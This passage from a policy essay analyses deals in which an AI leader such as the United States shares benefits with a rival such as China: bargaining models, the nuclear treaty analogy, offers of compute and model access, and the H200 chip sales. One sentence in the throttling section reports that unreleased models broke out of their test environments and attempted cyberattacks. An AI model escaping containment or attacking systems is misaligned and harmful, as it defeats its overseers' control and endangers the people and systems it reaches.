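
The last two columns show what happens if losing makes the rival worse off by 1 a period instead of 4. The rival now agrees at every gap, because coming second isn't so bad. But the leader refuses at every gap, because it would also lose less by being overtaken.

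High stakes help here because they make the leader afraid of a rival that is some way behind. This is surprising, since high stakes usually seem like an obstacle to cooperation. But they also make a close rival keener to race, so a deal that would otherwise work at a small gap may work only at a larger one.

### Turning discoveries into months

The gap in the model is a number of discoveries, not a length of time. With a 40% chance of success in each period, one discovery takes 2.5 periods on average, so a rival two discoveries behind would need about five periods to reach the leader's present position.

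A benefit loses 5% of its value with each period of delay, so the length of a period depends on how patient the states are. If a government discounts the future at 5% a year, a period lasts about a year, and a gap of two discoveries means a catch-up time of about five years. At 20% a year, a period lasts about three months, and the same gap means about 15 months. A rival seven months from catching up would then be about one discovery behind, and at that gap it refuses the deal.

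Stafford and Trager didn't choose the numbers to match real AI programmes, so these conversions aren't estimates of the lead America needs over China. They do show that "two discoveries" doesn't mean two months or two model releases. The model also gives both states the same chance of making a discovery. If the leader has far more chips, the rival is less likely to overtake it from any given gap, which would make the rival more willing to sign and the leader less willing to share.

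### Why promised payments can unravel

Instead of sharing what it knows, the leader could pay the rival to stop research. A single large payment doesn't work without some authority to enforce the contract, because the rival can take the money and continue. Regular payments solve this problem, but the leader keeps making discoveries while the rival is idle, so the gap grows. The rival's threat to start racing again then gets weaker, and the leader has less and less reason to pay.

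If a rival five discoveries behind would give up the race even without payment, the leader could stop paying once the gap reached five. A rival four behind would see this coming and might start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting the rival to quit the deal at four, would have no reason to pay at three. The same reasoning can extend back to the start, in which case the two sides never sign.

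How fast this happens depends on the pace of discovery. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, a rival at four can expect only 2.5 more periods of payments. If the chance is 5%, it can expect 20, which may be worth taking even though the payments will end. Stafford and Trager find that payments sustain a deal in some cases, including some where sharing technology doesn't. When discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing works where payments fail.

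Sharing solves the problem because the rival's knowledge keeps pace with the leader's. The gap between them stays constant, so the rival's threat to resume is as strong in the tenth year as in the first, and the leader still has a reason to share. A leader might prefer a rival that could never resume, but that rival would have no way to make the leader keep its promises.

Access to a model through an interface probably has the same weakness as payments. Stafford and Trager mention such access as a way to compensate the rival without sharing knowledge of how the technology works, though they don't model it. With rolling access, the rival's users always have the newest model, but its own developers fall further behind each year if its programme has stopped. After a few years, the leader could raise the price, reduce the service or cut it off, and the rival could do little to stop it.

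A leader can make its promise of access more believable by letting the rival keep a reserve programme, with enough staff and chips to restart if access stops. The rival then concedes less and saves less on development, so those savings cover less of the deal's cost. But a concession that leaves the rival able to restart may be the largest one it can safely make.

### If either side can hide its work

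In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also examine what happens if the rival can do research in secret. The rival still receives the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind than it was when it signed. If it gets lucky, it may win the race. But it can't make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the secret research and end the deal.

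For some parameter values, the rival would gain from secret research, and the leader expects this and refuses to sign. The rival does better by being honest, even though nobody checks, if transformative AI is likely to take a long time or if accidents are likely or harmful. It might also stay out of the race because research costs money and it will receive the leader's basic discoveries anyway.

Stafford and Trager add that a little cheating could help, since a rival that can keep a small programme going may be more willing to sign. They think large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because it needs many staff and much equipment. That is plausible for giant training runs, but a small team might find better algorithms with few chips.

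The leader can also cheat by hiding new discoveries from the rival. If the rival can't see them, it can't demand one older discovery for each new one. Stafford and Trager therefore look at a deal in which the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule, and the deal ends if the leader misses a delivery.

A fixed schedule can't adjust to how many discoveries the leader makes. With a 40% chance of a discovery per period, the leader makes 0.8 discoveries on average every two periods and 1.2 every three. If it must share one every two periods, the gap tends to close until the leader has nothing left to share. The rival can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. If the leader shares one every three periods, the gap tends to widen and the leader's fear of the rival fades.

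Deals of this kind can still work for some parameter values. Stafford and Trager's calculations suggest that discoveries must be neither too likely nor too unlikely, that their benefits must be neither too large nor too small, and that any one discovery must be unlikely to produce transformative AI. They tested hidden research and hidden discoveries separately, but in a real deal both sides might be hiding something, which would be harder to manage.

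### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got a right to civilian nuclear technology. Civilian technology corresponds to the shared discoveries in the model, and weapons to transformative AI.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't already have it. Many other states objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. Some of them were capable of building one, and American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several could do so within a decade. The objecting states insisted on access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the superpowers revised the draft from the second half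 of 1967. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Article III requires that inspections not hamper economic or technological development, and Article IV commits all the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

Stafford and Trager think the superpowers were willing to share nuclear technology because several states were close enough to building nuclear weapons to be a threat. They think most of the others were willing to sign because they weren't too close to having weapons and wanted help with nuclear energy.

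Dane Swango disputed this reading in 2014. He argued that when the United States ratified the treaty, it wasn't committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. If states could get the technology without signing, the offer of it can't have given them much reason to sign.

Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to selling the treaty to the states that would go without weapons. Even Swango reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they couldn't join unless they got something in return. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that after India's 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers began to require nonproliferation commitments in return for help, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join.

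Swango's objection is a strong account of American intentions in 1968, but the bargain could still have mattered to the states that signed. It is harder to tell how much, because some also had security guarantees from a superpower, which may have been worth far more to them than help with reactors. India, one of the states closest to a bomb, never joined. That fits the prediction that a rival can be too close to catching up for an offered benefit to persuade it, though India had other reasons for staying out.

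The shared technology may also have helped some recipients towards a bomb. Several studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but that count doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of inspections, alliances and the cost of a bomb.

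The nuclear nonproliferation treaty is now under strain. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists questions whether the treaty's rules still guide policy. During the ceasefire in the American war with Iran, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* predicted that the treaty conference in New York would produce no new nonproliferation initiatives and, at best, a document reaffirming the core bargain.

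The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on what the leader gives up. A reactor and a bomb are different products, so a nuclear power could share reactors and withhold bombs. But many of the abilities that make an AI model useful for ordinary work also help with AI research, so an AI leader would find it harder to share the benefit without shortening the rival's catch-up time.

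### The range of leads at which both would sign

A deal is possible only if the leader's lead is large enough that the rival would rather accept the offer than keep trying to catch up, and small enough that the leader would rather share the benefit than keep everything for itself.

The window can also be expressed as a range of catch-up times. For the concession costing 150 in the earlier example, the lower edge is the break-even catch-up time of about 19 months, ignoring saved development costs. For the upper edge, suppose the leader values the rival's restraint at 200 when its lead is one year, and that this value halves with each further year of lead because the rival becomes less likely to overtake it. If the benefit costs the leader 40 to provide, the leader is willing to provide it until its lead reaches about 40 months. The two sides can therefore agree at any lead between about 19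 and 40 months.

If the benefit costs the leader 150 to provide, the leader will provide it only if its lead is below about 17 months. The rival won't sign unless the lead is at least 19 months, so no lead would make this deal work. The leader would have to find a benefit that cost it less, or ask for a smaller concession.

Stafford and Trager's model also has empty windows. The window is empty in the example with a lower cost of losing (κ = 1), where the leader always refuses. It is also empty if basic discoveries are too valuable. Raising α from 0.9 to 1.5 in the main example makes the leader refuse at every gap, because keeping a discovery to itself is worth more than avoiding a race. This is a serious problem for AI. Today's models already bring in a lot of money, so a leader may find its newest discoveries too profitable to share, even with a rival it fears.

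In other cases the window has no upper edge, so the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is. This can happen because a distant rival may still cause accidents that hurt everyone. When the lead is very large, the leader's choice in the model becomes simple. Keeping one more discovery to itself gains it half of α per period until the race ends, and the rival's renewed research costs it λφ per period over the same time. It therefore continues to share if

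λφ ≥ α/2

In the main example, the expected harm from accidents, λφ, is 0.25. This is less than half of α (0.45), so a leader that is far enough ahead stops sharing. If λφ were 0.5, the rival would still refuse at a gap of one, but the two sides could agree at any gap of two or more.

A leader with a large lead sometimes doesn't need a deal, because a rival that is far enough behind will give up research on its own if basic discoveries are worth little. A leader that expects its lead to become permanent may also see no reason to offer the rival access, even though the rival would value access most in that case.

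A leader has less reason to share out of fear of accidents if a distant rival is unlikely to cause them. Stafford and Trager assume that the chance of an accident is the same however far behind the rival is. Using a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a rival that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. If that is right, a leader several years ahead has little to fear from the rival's accidents for now, and the window again has an upper edge.

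## Choose which benefit to offer

If no lead would make a deal acceptable to both sides, the leader can try offering a different benefit. The rival has a separate catch-up time for each benefit. For instance, it could be seven months from an equally good model but many years from making equally good chips. A negotiator should value each offer using the governing wait, which is the time the rival would need to replace that benefit without the deal.

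In the full GovAI report, Clare and colleagues divide AI benefits into three forms: resources for building AI (such as compute and training methods), access to finished AI systems, and a share of the money AI makes. They also suggest that a United States with a dominant lead might offer competitor states restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A close rival might also want a say in how the leader uses AI.

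### Model access

The value of access to a model depends on how long the rival would need to match it. If that takes seven months, as in the earlier examples, early access to a capability worth 100 a year is worth only 57. But lawful access would be new to China. In January 2025, according to Clare and colleagues, China was one of the few countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered neither their chatbots nor their APIs.

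Access through an interface also gives the rival extra computing capacity, because the model runs on the leader's chips, and the rival can't replace that capacity in seven months. Suppose 60 of the yearly benefit comes from the model's quality and 40 from the capacity, which the rival would need five years to build. The quality is then worth 34 and the capacity 177, so capacity makes up more than four-fifths of the total. A leader that offered its best model but allowed few requests would withhold most of what a rival short of chips wanted.

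### Compute

When the leader offers compute itself, the value of the offer depends on how long the rival would need to build chips and the factories that make them. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, was six times better than the best chip available to China. The speaker said China didn't plan to match the H200 for two years and might not make a dramatically better chip for a decade. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says China still depends on foreign firms for advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips. It reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, with less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produced.

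If a rival would otherwise wait two years for compute that brings it a benefit of 100 a year, the offer is worth 190. If the wait would be five years, the offer is worth 442. That is nearly eight times the value of a model that brings the same yearly benefit but that the rival could match in seven months. Clare and colleagues warn that compute is of limited use to a country without the talent to use it. A close rival already has that talent, so extra chips should be worth more to it than to most countries.

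### Money and shares

A cash payment is worth the same to the rival however soon it catches up. As Clare and colleagues point out, cash is also more flexible than AI access, because the recipient can spend it on anything. The value of a promised share in AI's gains depends on how long the leader's profits last and whether anyone can make the leader pay.

If the rival catches up, it can reduce the leader's profits. Suppose the rival owns 5% of a leader that makes 1,000 a year in profit. If competition from the rival's own model cut that profit by 40%, the rival's yearly dividend would fall from 50 to 30. Unlike a fixed payment, shares therefore give the rival a modest reason not to race. But if the rival could already buy the same shares on a stock exchange, the offer adds only the discount on their price.

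Enforcement is the bigger problem, because a rival state couldn't rely on a court to collect what the leader owed it. Clare and colleagues think AI companies would be more likely to keep the proposed Windfall Clause, a promise to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold, if it were legally binding from the start. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above it going to a non-profit, but was reportedly planning to drop this model by early 2025. Governments don't have a much better record, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

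The sums would also be very large. In the earlier example, a rival seven months from success gave up 1,920 by ending its programme, about 19 years of the capability's full benefit. If the leader paid in instalments, it would have less reason to keep paying as the idle rival fell further behind.

### A say in the leader's decisions

A veto over certain uses of the leader's AI could remain valuable after the rival catches up, because the leader's systems could still threaten the rival. A guarantee about how the leader will use its AI, such as a promise never to attack the rival's nuclear command systems with it, could remain valuable for the same reason.

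The United States and China set a small precedent in 2024 when they agreed that a human, not an AI, would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* calls this sensible but doubts that it is a template for harder agreements, because Beijing is far less likely to accept limits on developing AI. A guarantee offered as a benefit would limit the leader, so this reluctance wouldn't stop Beijing from accepting it. Beijing would still have to concede something in return. It would also have trouble checking that the leader kept its word, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what a model did inside a military network.

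A seat in an institution run by the leader may be worth less, because the rival can set up its own. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reported that Beijing launched an international body for AI cooperation in July.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose sharing the development of AI itself. Their lab would merge two leading companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investments into it. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split inference compute roughly equally. Inference compute is the computing power that runs finished models.

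Goldstein and Salib rejected a simpler deal, in which each country would promise to share its best model, because either country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. If the joint laboratory were the best in the world, both countries would know that they had the best model available. A secret national project could still overtake it, but this would be harder if the laboratory had already hired the top researchers and bought the most chips.

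This offer would remove the rival's wait entirely, but the leader would give up a great deal. If inference compute is divided today in the same seven-to-one ratio as AI compute overall, an equal split would give China four times what it has now, and America would lose 43% of its own. If the partnership collapsed, China would also keep whatever its researchers had learned. Goldstein and Salib accept these losses because they think coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation in a war. A leader confident of staying first would have little reason to agree.

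### What the rival wants most often speeds it up most

Some benefits speed up the rival's own research, which shortens the wait that makes the offer valuable. Suppose a rival is two years from a capability and keeps working on it during a one-year deal. If the benefit doesn't help its research, the rival will be a year away when the deal comes up for renewal, and another offer of the same capability will be worth 98. If the benefit makes its research 50% faster, it will be six months away and the offer will be worth 49. If its research goes twice as fast, it will have caught up and the leader will have nothing to renew.

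The rival counts faster research as a gain, so it may concede more for the first deal. But that faster research later leaves the leader with a smaller lead and less to bargain with. Clare and colleagues also warn that sharing certain technologies could narrow the gap and so persuade a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Model weights probably speed up research more than any other form of model access, because the rival can modify the model and use it to train successors without the leader seeing. More chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. Chipmaking tools do this too, and they also shorten the wait for chips. Chiu (2026) argues in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that American and allied firms are already speeding up China's progress in lithography by servicing equipment there.

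Monitored access gives away less, although the leader is unlikely to catch all distillation. The leader could also write a ban on distillation into the deal. Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington is inconsistent when it treats American training on the world's writing as fair use and Chinese training on American outputs as an attack. A rival that agreed would see accepting the ban as a concession and want something in return.

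Finished products do the least to help the rival catch up. A new medicine cures patients without showing anyone how to build the model that helped discover it. Its value to the rival depends on how long the rival would otherwise take to develop or buy an equivalent drug, which could be years even if the rival will match the model in months. The leader could also use its model to find flaws in widely used open-source software and give the rival the repairs. Clare and colleagues describe a similar practice in space, where the United States shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

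These safer benefits are unlikely to persuade a rival to show much restraint. A government that wants AI mainly for military power won't give up an AI training programme in exchange for medicines, especially if it could buy them from drug companies anyway.

### Instalments

A leader can reduce the risk of being cheated by delivering the benefit in parts, with each part following a period of compliance by the rival. If the benefit is a model, the whole schedule has to be short, because a rival seven months from matching the model gains nothing from a part that arrives in month eight.

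Instalments suit compute better because a rival takes longer to catch up. Suppose a leader agrees to supply cloud compute worth 100 a year for five years. The rival couldn't build the same capacity in that time, but would gain 150 by breaking the agreement. When two years remain, the compute still to come is worth 190, so the rival keeps to the agreement. When one year remains, it is worth 98, so the rival does better by cheating. A leader that expects this won't want to deliver the last instalment. The rival may then have reason to cheat a year earlier, and so on back to the start of the deal. An open-ended agreement has no last instalment that both sides can foresee.

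### Revocable access

Clare and colleagues note that a provider can expand, reduce or end cloud compute as needed, which makes it as easy to withdraw as access through an interface. The developer of an open model can't recall it but may keep some influence through the services that users need to run it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China doing this by giving model weights away and selling the products around them. This approach would probably fail with a rival that had its own cloud companies.

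Being able to revoke the offer protects the leader but makes the offer less attractive. Suppose the rival thinks there is a constant 20% yearly risk that the leader will cut it off for no good reason. This has the same effect in the formula as adding 20 percentage points to the discount rate. With a seven-month wait, the value of the offer falls only from 57 to 54, but with a five-year wait, it falls from 442 to 285. So fear of a cut-off most reduces the value of compute offers, where the leader has the most to offer. The reduction is even larger if the rival has closed its own programme.

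Recent events would make that fear reasonable. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday. The US Commerce Department had sent a letter restricting foreign access, which shut out even Canadians. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026), the government later allowed access again, but officials were still considering export controls on the most advanced models, so a company can't credibly promise a rival access that its own government might stop within days.

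### Older versions

The leader could limit the help it gives by offering an older version, but this works badly for models. If the rival is seven months from matching the newest model, a four-month-old version saves it only three months and is worth 25, and an eight-month-old one is worth nothing. It works better for chips. If the rival would need five years to match the leader's best chip, a design two years behind it would still provide 279 of the original 442.

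The H200 fits this pattern because it was an older chip but still far better than anything China could make. Yet The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) says that China didn't want the chips Washington had agreed to sell it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) suggests a reason: Beijing is trying to do without American chips so that its own industry will develop. Imports would help Chinese AI companies now but take customers from Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing may see part of the benefit as a drawback.

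### Access tied to compliance

The leader can also make access depend on good behaviour and use the benefit itself to monitor that behaviour. Clare and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify what customers are computing, to check that nobody uses shared chips to train high-risk models. Future chips might have controls built in, though this needs much more research.

Such checks cover only the chips that the leader can see. A rival could follow the rules on the leader's cloud while training a forbidden model in its own data centres. The deal would therefore still need inspections of those data centres, which the rival might find harder to accept than the cap on training.

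### Relief from restrictions

A leader that restricts exports can offer to lift the restrictions. If controls raise the rival's wait for chips from two years to five, an exemption that provides compute worth 100 a year is worth 442 instead of 190. The exemption also earns money for the leader's chip companies. The US House Select Committee on the CCP complains that gaps in US rules and their enforcement have kept Washington from fully using China's dependence on foreign chips and cloud services.

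Rhodium Group's projections show how much relief could be worth by comparing strict enforcement with a looser policy in which Chinese companies rent American compute through US cloud providers. The table gives American compute in 2030 as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms.

| China's own chip production | Strict controls | Looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
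| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

If American compute were the same under both policies, relief would multiply China's compute by 3.4 if its chip production grew slowly and by 1.7 if it grew quickly. The extra compute would be about 13–14% of the American total in both cases. But if each doubling of compute brings an equal benefit, the extra compute would be worth about 2.4 times as much to China if its chip production grew slowly than if it grew quickly. The catch-up argument therefore applies to relief too, because relief is worth less to China the faster it can expand its own chip production.

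A restriction that is easy to evade has little bargaining value, because a rival won't make concessions for permission to do what it already does. Rhodium Group treats stopping smuggling and unregulated remote access as a precondition for either policy. In November 2026, the Commerce Department closed a remote-access loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American compute in overseas data centres, so Washington can now offer permission to rent it in a trade.

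### Do restrictions shorten the wait later?

Restrictions also give the rival a reason to build its own supply. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the controls the United States introduced in October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and expresses doubt that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a similar warning against banning even the weaker chips American companies had designed to comply with the rules. Tech Policy Press's *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft* lists several methods that Beijing is funding to get around its lack of lithography machines. It adds that hopes of freezing a capability gap have repeatedly proved too optimistic.

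So far, though, China's greater effort hasn't closed the gap in chips. David Feith, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, says China's best AI chips are falling further behind America's, largely because of American export controls. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), Alan Estevez says China is a couple of generations behind and credits the limits on chipmaking tools. Estevez ran the export controls under President Biden and has an interest in defending them, but the low output reported for Huawei supports this view.

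The self-reliance objection is stronger as a warning about timing. If the rival needs five years to catch up, and that time falls by a year every year, relief is worth 442 today and 190 in three years. A leader that wants to trade relief for a concession should do so before the rival's factories are ready. It should also relax limits on chips before limits on chipmaking tools, since the tools would help the rival do without the leader's chips.

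### Threatening to throttle

Goldstein and Salib published their case for throttling in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. Several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. The threat of throttling is meant to secure a "pacing" deal, in which both countries would slow frontier development.

According to the catch-up argument, such a threat works by lengthening the rival's wait if it refuses. This wouldn't be enough to make a close rival give up its programme. In the earlier example, lengthening the wait from seven months to two years lowers the programme's value only from 1,920 to 1,730. A mutual slowdown requires much less of the rival, because it keeps its programme and the leader slows down too. The arithmetic therefore supports their view that China won't accept permanent second place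 but might accept a deal that binds both sides.

The strength of the threat depends on what the United States would throttle. Ordinary trade looks like a weak choice. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points from 2017 to 2024, while total imports kept rising as firms moved their sourcing to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. China can also retaliate, since it controls about 70% of the world's rare earth supply and, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, has already withheld important shipments of minerals and magnets. McFaul (2026) estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

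Chips and remote compute are better targets because China has few other places to get them, but Washington must be willing to restrict them. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls for fear of upsetting a trade truce. The November 2026 rule on remote compute, issued days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, makes a threat of restrictions more believable. But Rhodium Group expects worries about Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from fully committing to tighter controls.

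A threat may also convince Beijing that the safety proposal is a cover for containment. In September, Amodei called for an industry slowdown and also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips. China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest for this reason. That is good advice for measures both governments already want, such as a channel for reporting incidents. It is less helpful for a burdensome limit on training, which a rival is unlikely to accept without something in return.

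### The offers compared

The ratings below are for a rival that is close to the leader in models but short of chips, as China is.

| Benefit | Governing wait | Effect on the rival's catch-up | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored model access | Months for the model, years for the computing capacity that comes with it | Moderate, through distillation and help with research | Easy |
| Model weights | Months | Large | Practically impossible |
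| Cloud compute | Years | Large, unless the provider limits training | Easy |
| Chips | Years | Large for models, but may slow the rival's own chipmakers | New sales easy to stop, delivered chips hard to recover |
| Chipmaking tools and servicing | Years | Largest for chips | Servicing easy to stop, tools hard to recover |
| Payments and dividends | None, but depends on the leader's profits and on enforcement | Small to moderate, since money buys chips and researchers | Easy |
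| Medicines and other finished products | Time to develop or buy an equivalent, often years | Very small | Supplies easy to stop, published knowledge impossible to recall |
| A veto or a guarantee about use | Keeps its value after catch-up | Small | Easy to break, sometimes without the rival noticing |
| Joint laboratory | None, because the rival gets each model at once | Very large | Access can end, but know-how stays |
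| Relief from restrictions | Time to replace whatever the leader restricts | Same as for the goods it releases | Easy to reimpose, but goods already delivered stay |

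## Test the estimate against offers already made

A rival that is close behind in models but years behind in chips should value an offer of chips much more than an offer of model access. China is such a rival, yet it turned down most of the chips the United States offered. Of the four cases considered here, this one is the most informative about the catch-up argument. The other three are the US–China talks on AI in late 2026, the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, and the 1958 nuclear agreement between the United States and Britain.

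### Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had made the H20 slow enough to comply with earlier export controls, and Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended that month. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 in the same quarter, mostly for stock and orders it no longer had a use for (Nvidia, 2026).

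Washington soon changed its mind. It began issuing licences in July, according to Fortune (2025), and in August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds. But Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under these licences. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

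According to the legal news site JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200, this time for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Nvidia had to show that the exports wouldn't delay American orders. It could ship China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely.

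In return, the US government wanted money and a bigger market for American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The rule did not require Beijing to cap training, admit inspectors or slow its AI programme. This was a sale with conditions on the seller and the buyers, so it can't show how large a concession Beijing would make for chips.

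The offer does give some evidence of how much China valued the chips. The estimate given at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing was that China didn't plan to match the H200 for two years. Compute that brings 100 a year is worth 190 to a rival that would otherwise wait two years, and Beijing could have had it for almost no concession. A negotiator using those figures in December 2025 would have expected China to buy as many H200s as it could.

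Instead, Beijing kept most of them out. By mid-January the White House adviser David Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Even then, most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

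Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to late October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of the total revenue Nvidia had forecast for the quarter. On 17 November Kress, by then acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China.

### Why China bought so few

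Huawei's progress is the explanation closest to the catch-up argument. Huawei already sold AI chips with more raw computing performance than the H20, though none that matched the H200. China's wait for something as good as the H20 was therefore short or already over, so the H20 should have been harder to sell than the H200. The sales fit this, since in one quarter Nvidia sold about 40 times as much of the H200's generation as it had ever sold under the H20 licences.

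But Huawei can't have caused the collapse in H20 sales by itself. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion worth of H20s in one quarter, when Huawei's chips were already faster on paper, and almost none about six months later. Some customers may have stocked up before the April restriction, which would exaggerate the fall. Huawei also makes too few chips to replace the missing H20s. Anthropic, which favours strict controls, cites an analysis estimating that the total computing performance of Huawei's chips will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

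Fear of dependence fits the timing better. Between April 2025 and November 2026 Washington restricted the H20, allowed it again, allowed the H200, and then barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. In *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?*, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, who advises China's foreign ministry, told Ng (2026) this showed that the United States "can tighten restrictions at any time". According to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

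A rough calculation shows how this fear could outweigh a long wait. Suppose American compute would bring China 100 a year, Chinese chips could replace it in two years, and Beijing expects Washington to stop sales after one year. That year's supply is worth about 98. If the imports take customers from Chinese chipmakers and delay their equivalent chip by a year, China loses about 88. A delay of a little over 13 months would leave China worse off than buying nothing. Delivered chips keep working for years after sales stop, so the delay would have to be longer than this to justify refusing.

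Chinese opinion is divided on whether imports cause any such delay. Wu described one camp that wants to keep buying American chips for their performance and another that wants to concentrate on domestic ones. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that they would slow self-sufficiency. The companies get most of the benefit from imported chips, while the government worries about the domestic chip industry and about being cut off. The formulas treat the rival as one decision-maker, but here the companies that wanted the chips needed the government's permission.

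Security worries probably explain less. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied building. The American rule for the H200 can't have reassured Beijing, since it routes the chips through an American laboratory and requires a list of remote users. But Beijing later let two of its largest technology companies import some H200s, which it would hardly have done if it thought every chip was a serious threat. Security may well have been a reason to keep the chips away from government and military networks.

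Chinese developers also had other compute. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and banned from export to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks this training may have happened in data centres abroad. If so, the developers' alternative to the H200 was much better than China's domestic chips suggest, and the H200 added less to what they had. The catch-up argument implies this smaller benefit, but only if the estimate includes rented and smuggled chips as well as Huawei's.

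Fear of dependence and the wish to protect domestic chipmakers seem to explain most of the refusal. Huawei's progress helps explain why the H20 did worse than the H200. The case is evidence against using the length of the wait alone to predict what a rival will accept.

### The US–China talks of September to November 2026

The talks began just after Amodei (2026) publicly appealed for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety.

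Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

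He wanted to gain this time without giving up America's lead. He also asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China would have had to slow down while still cut off from the best hardware, and its only gain would have been a lower risk of disaster, which everyone else would share.

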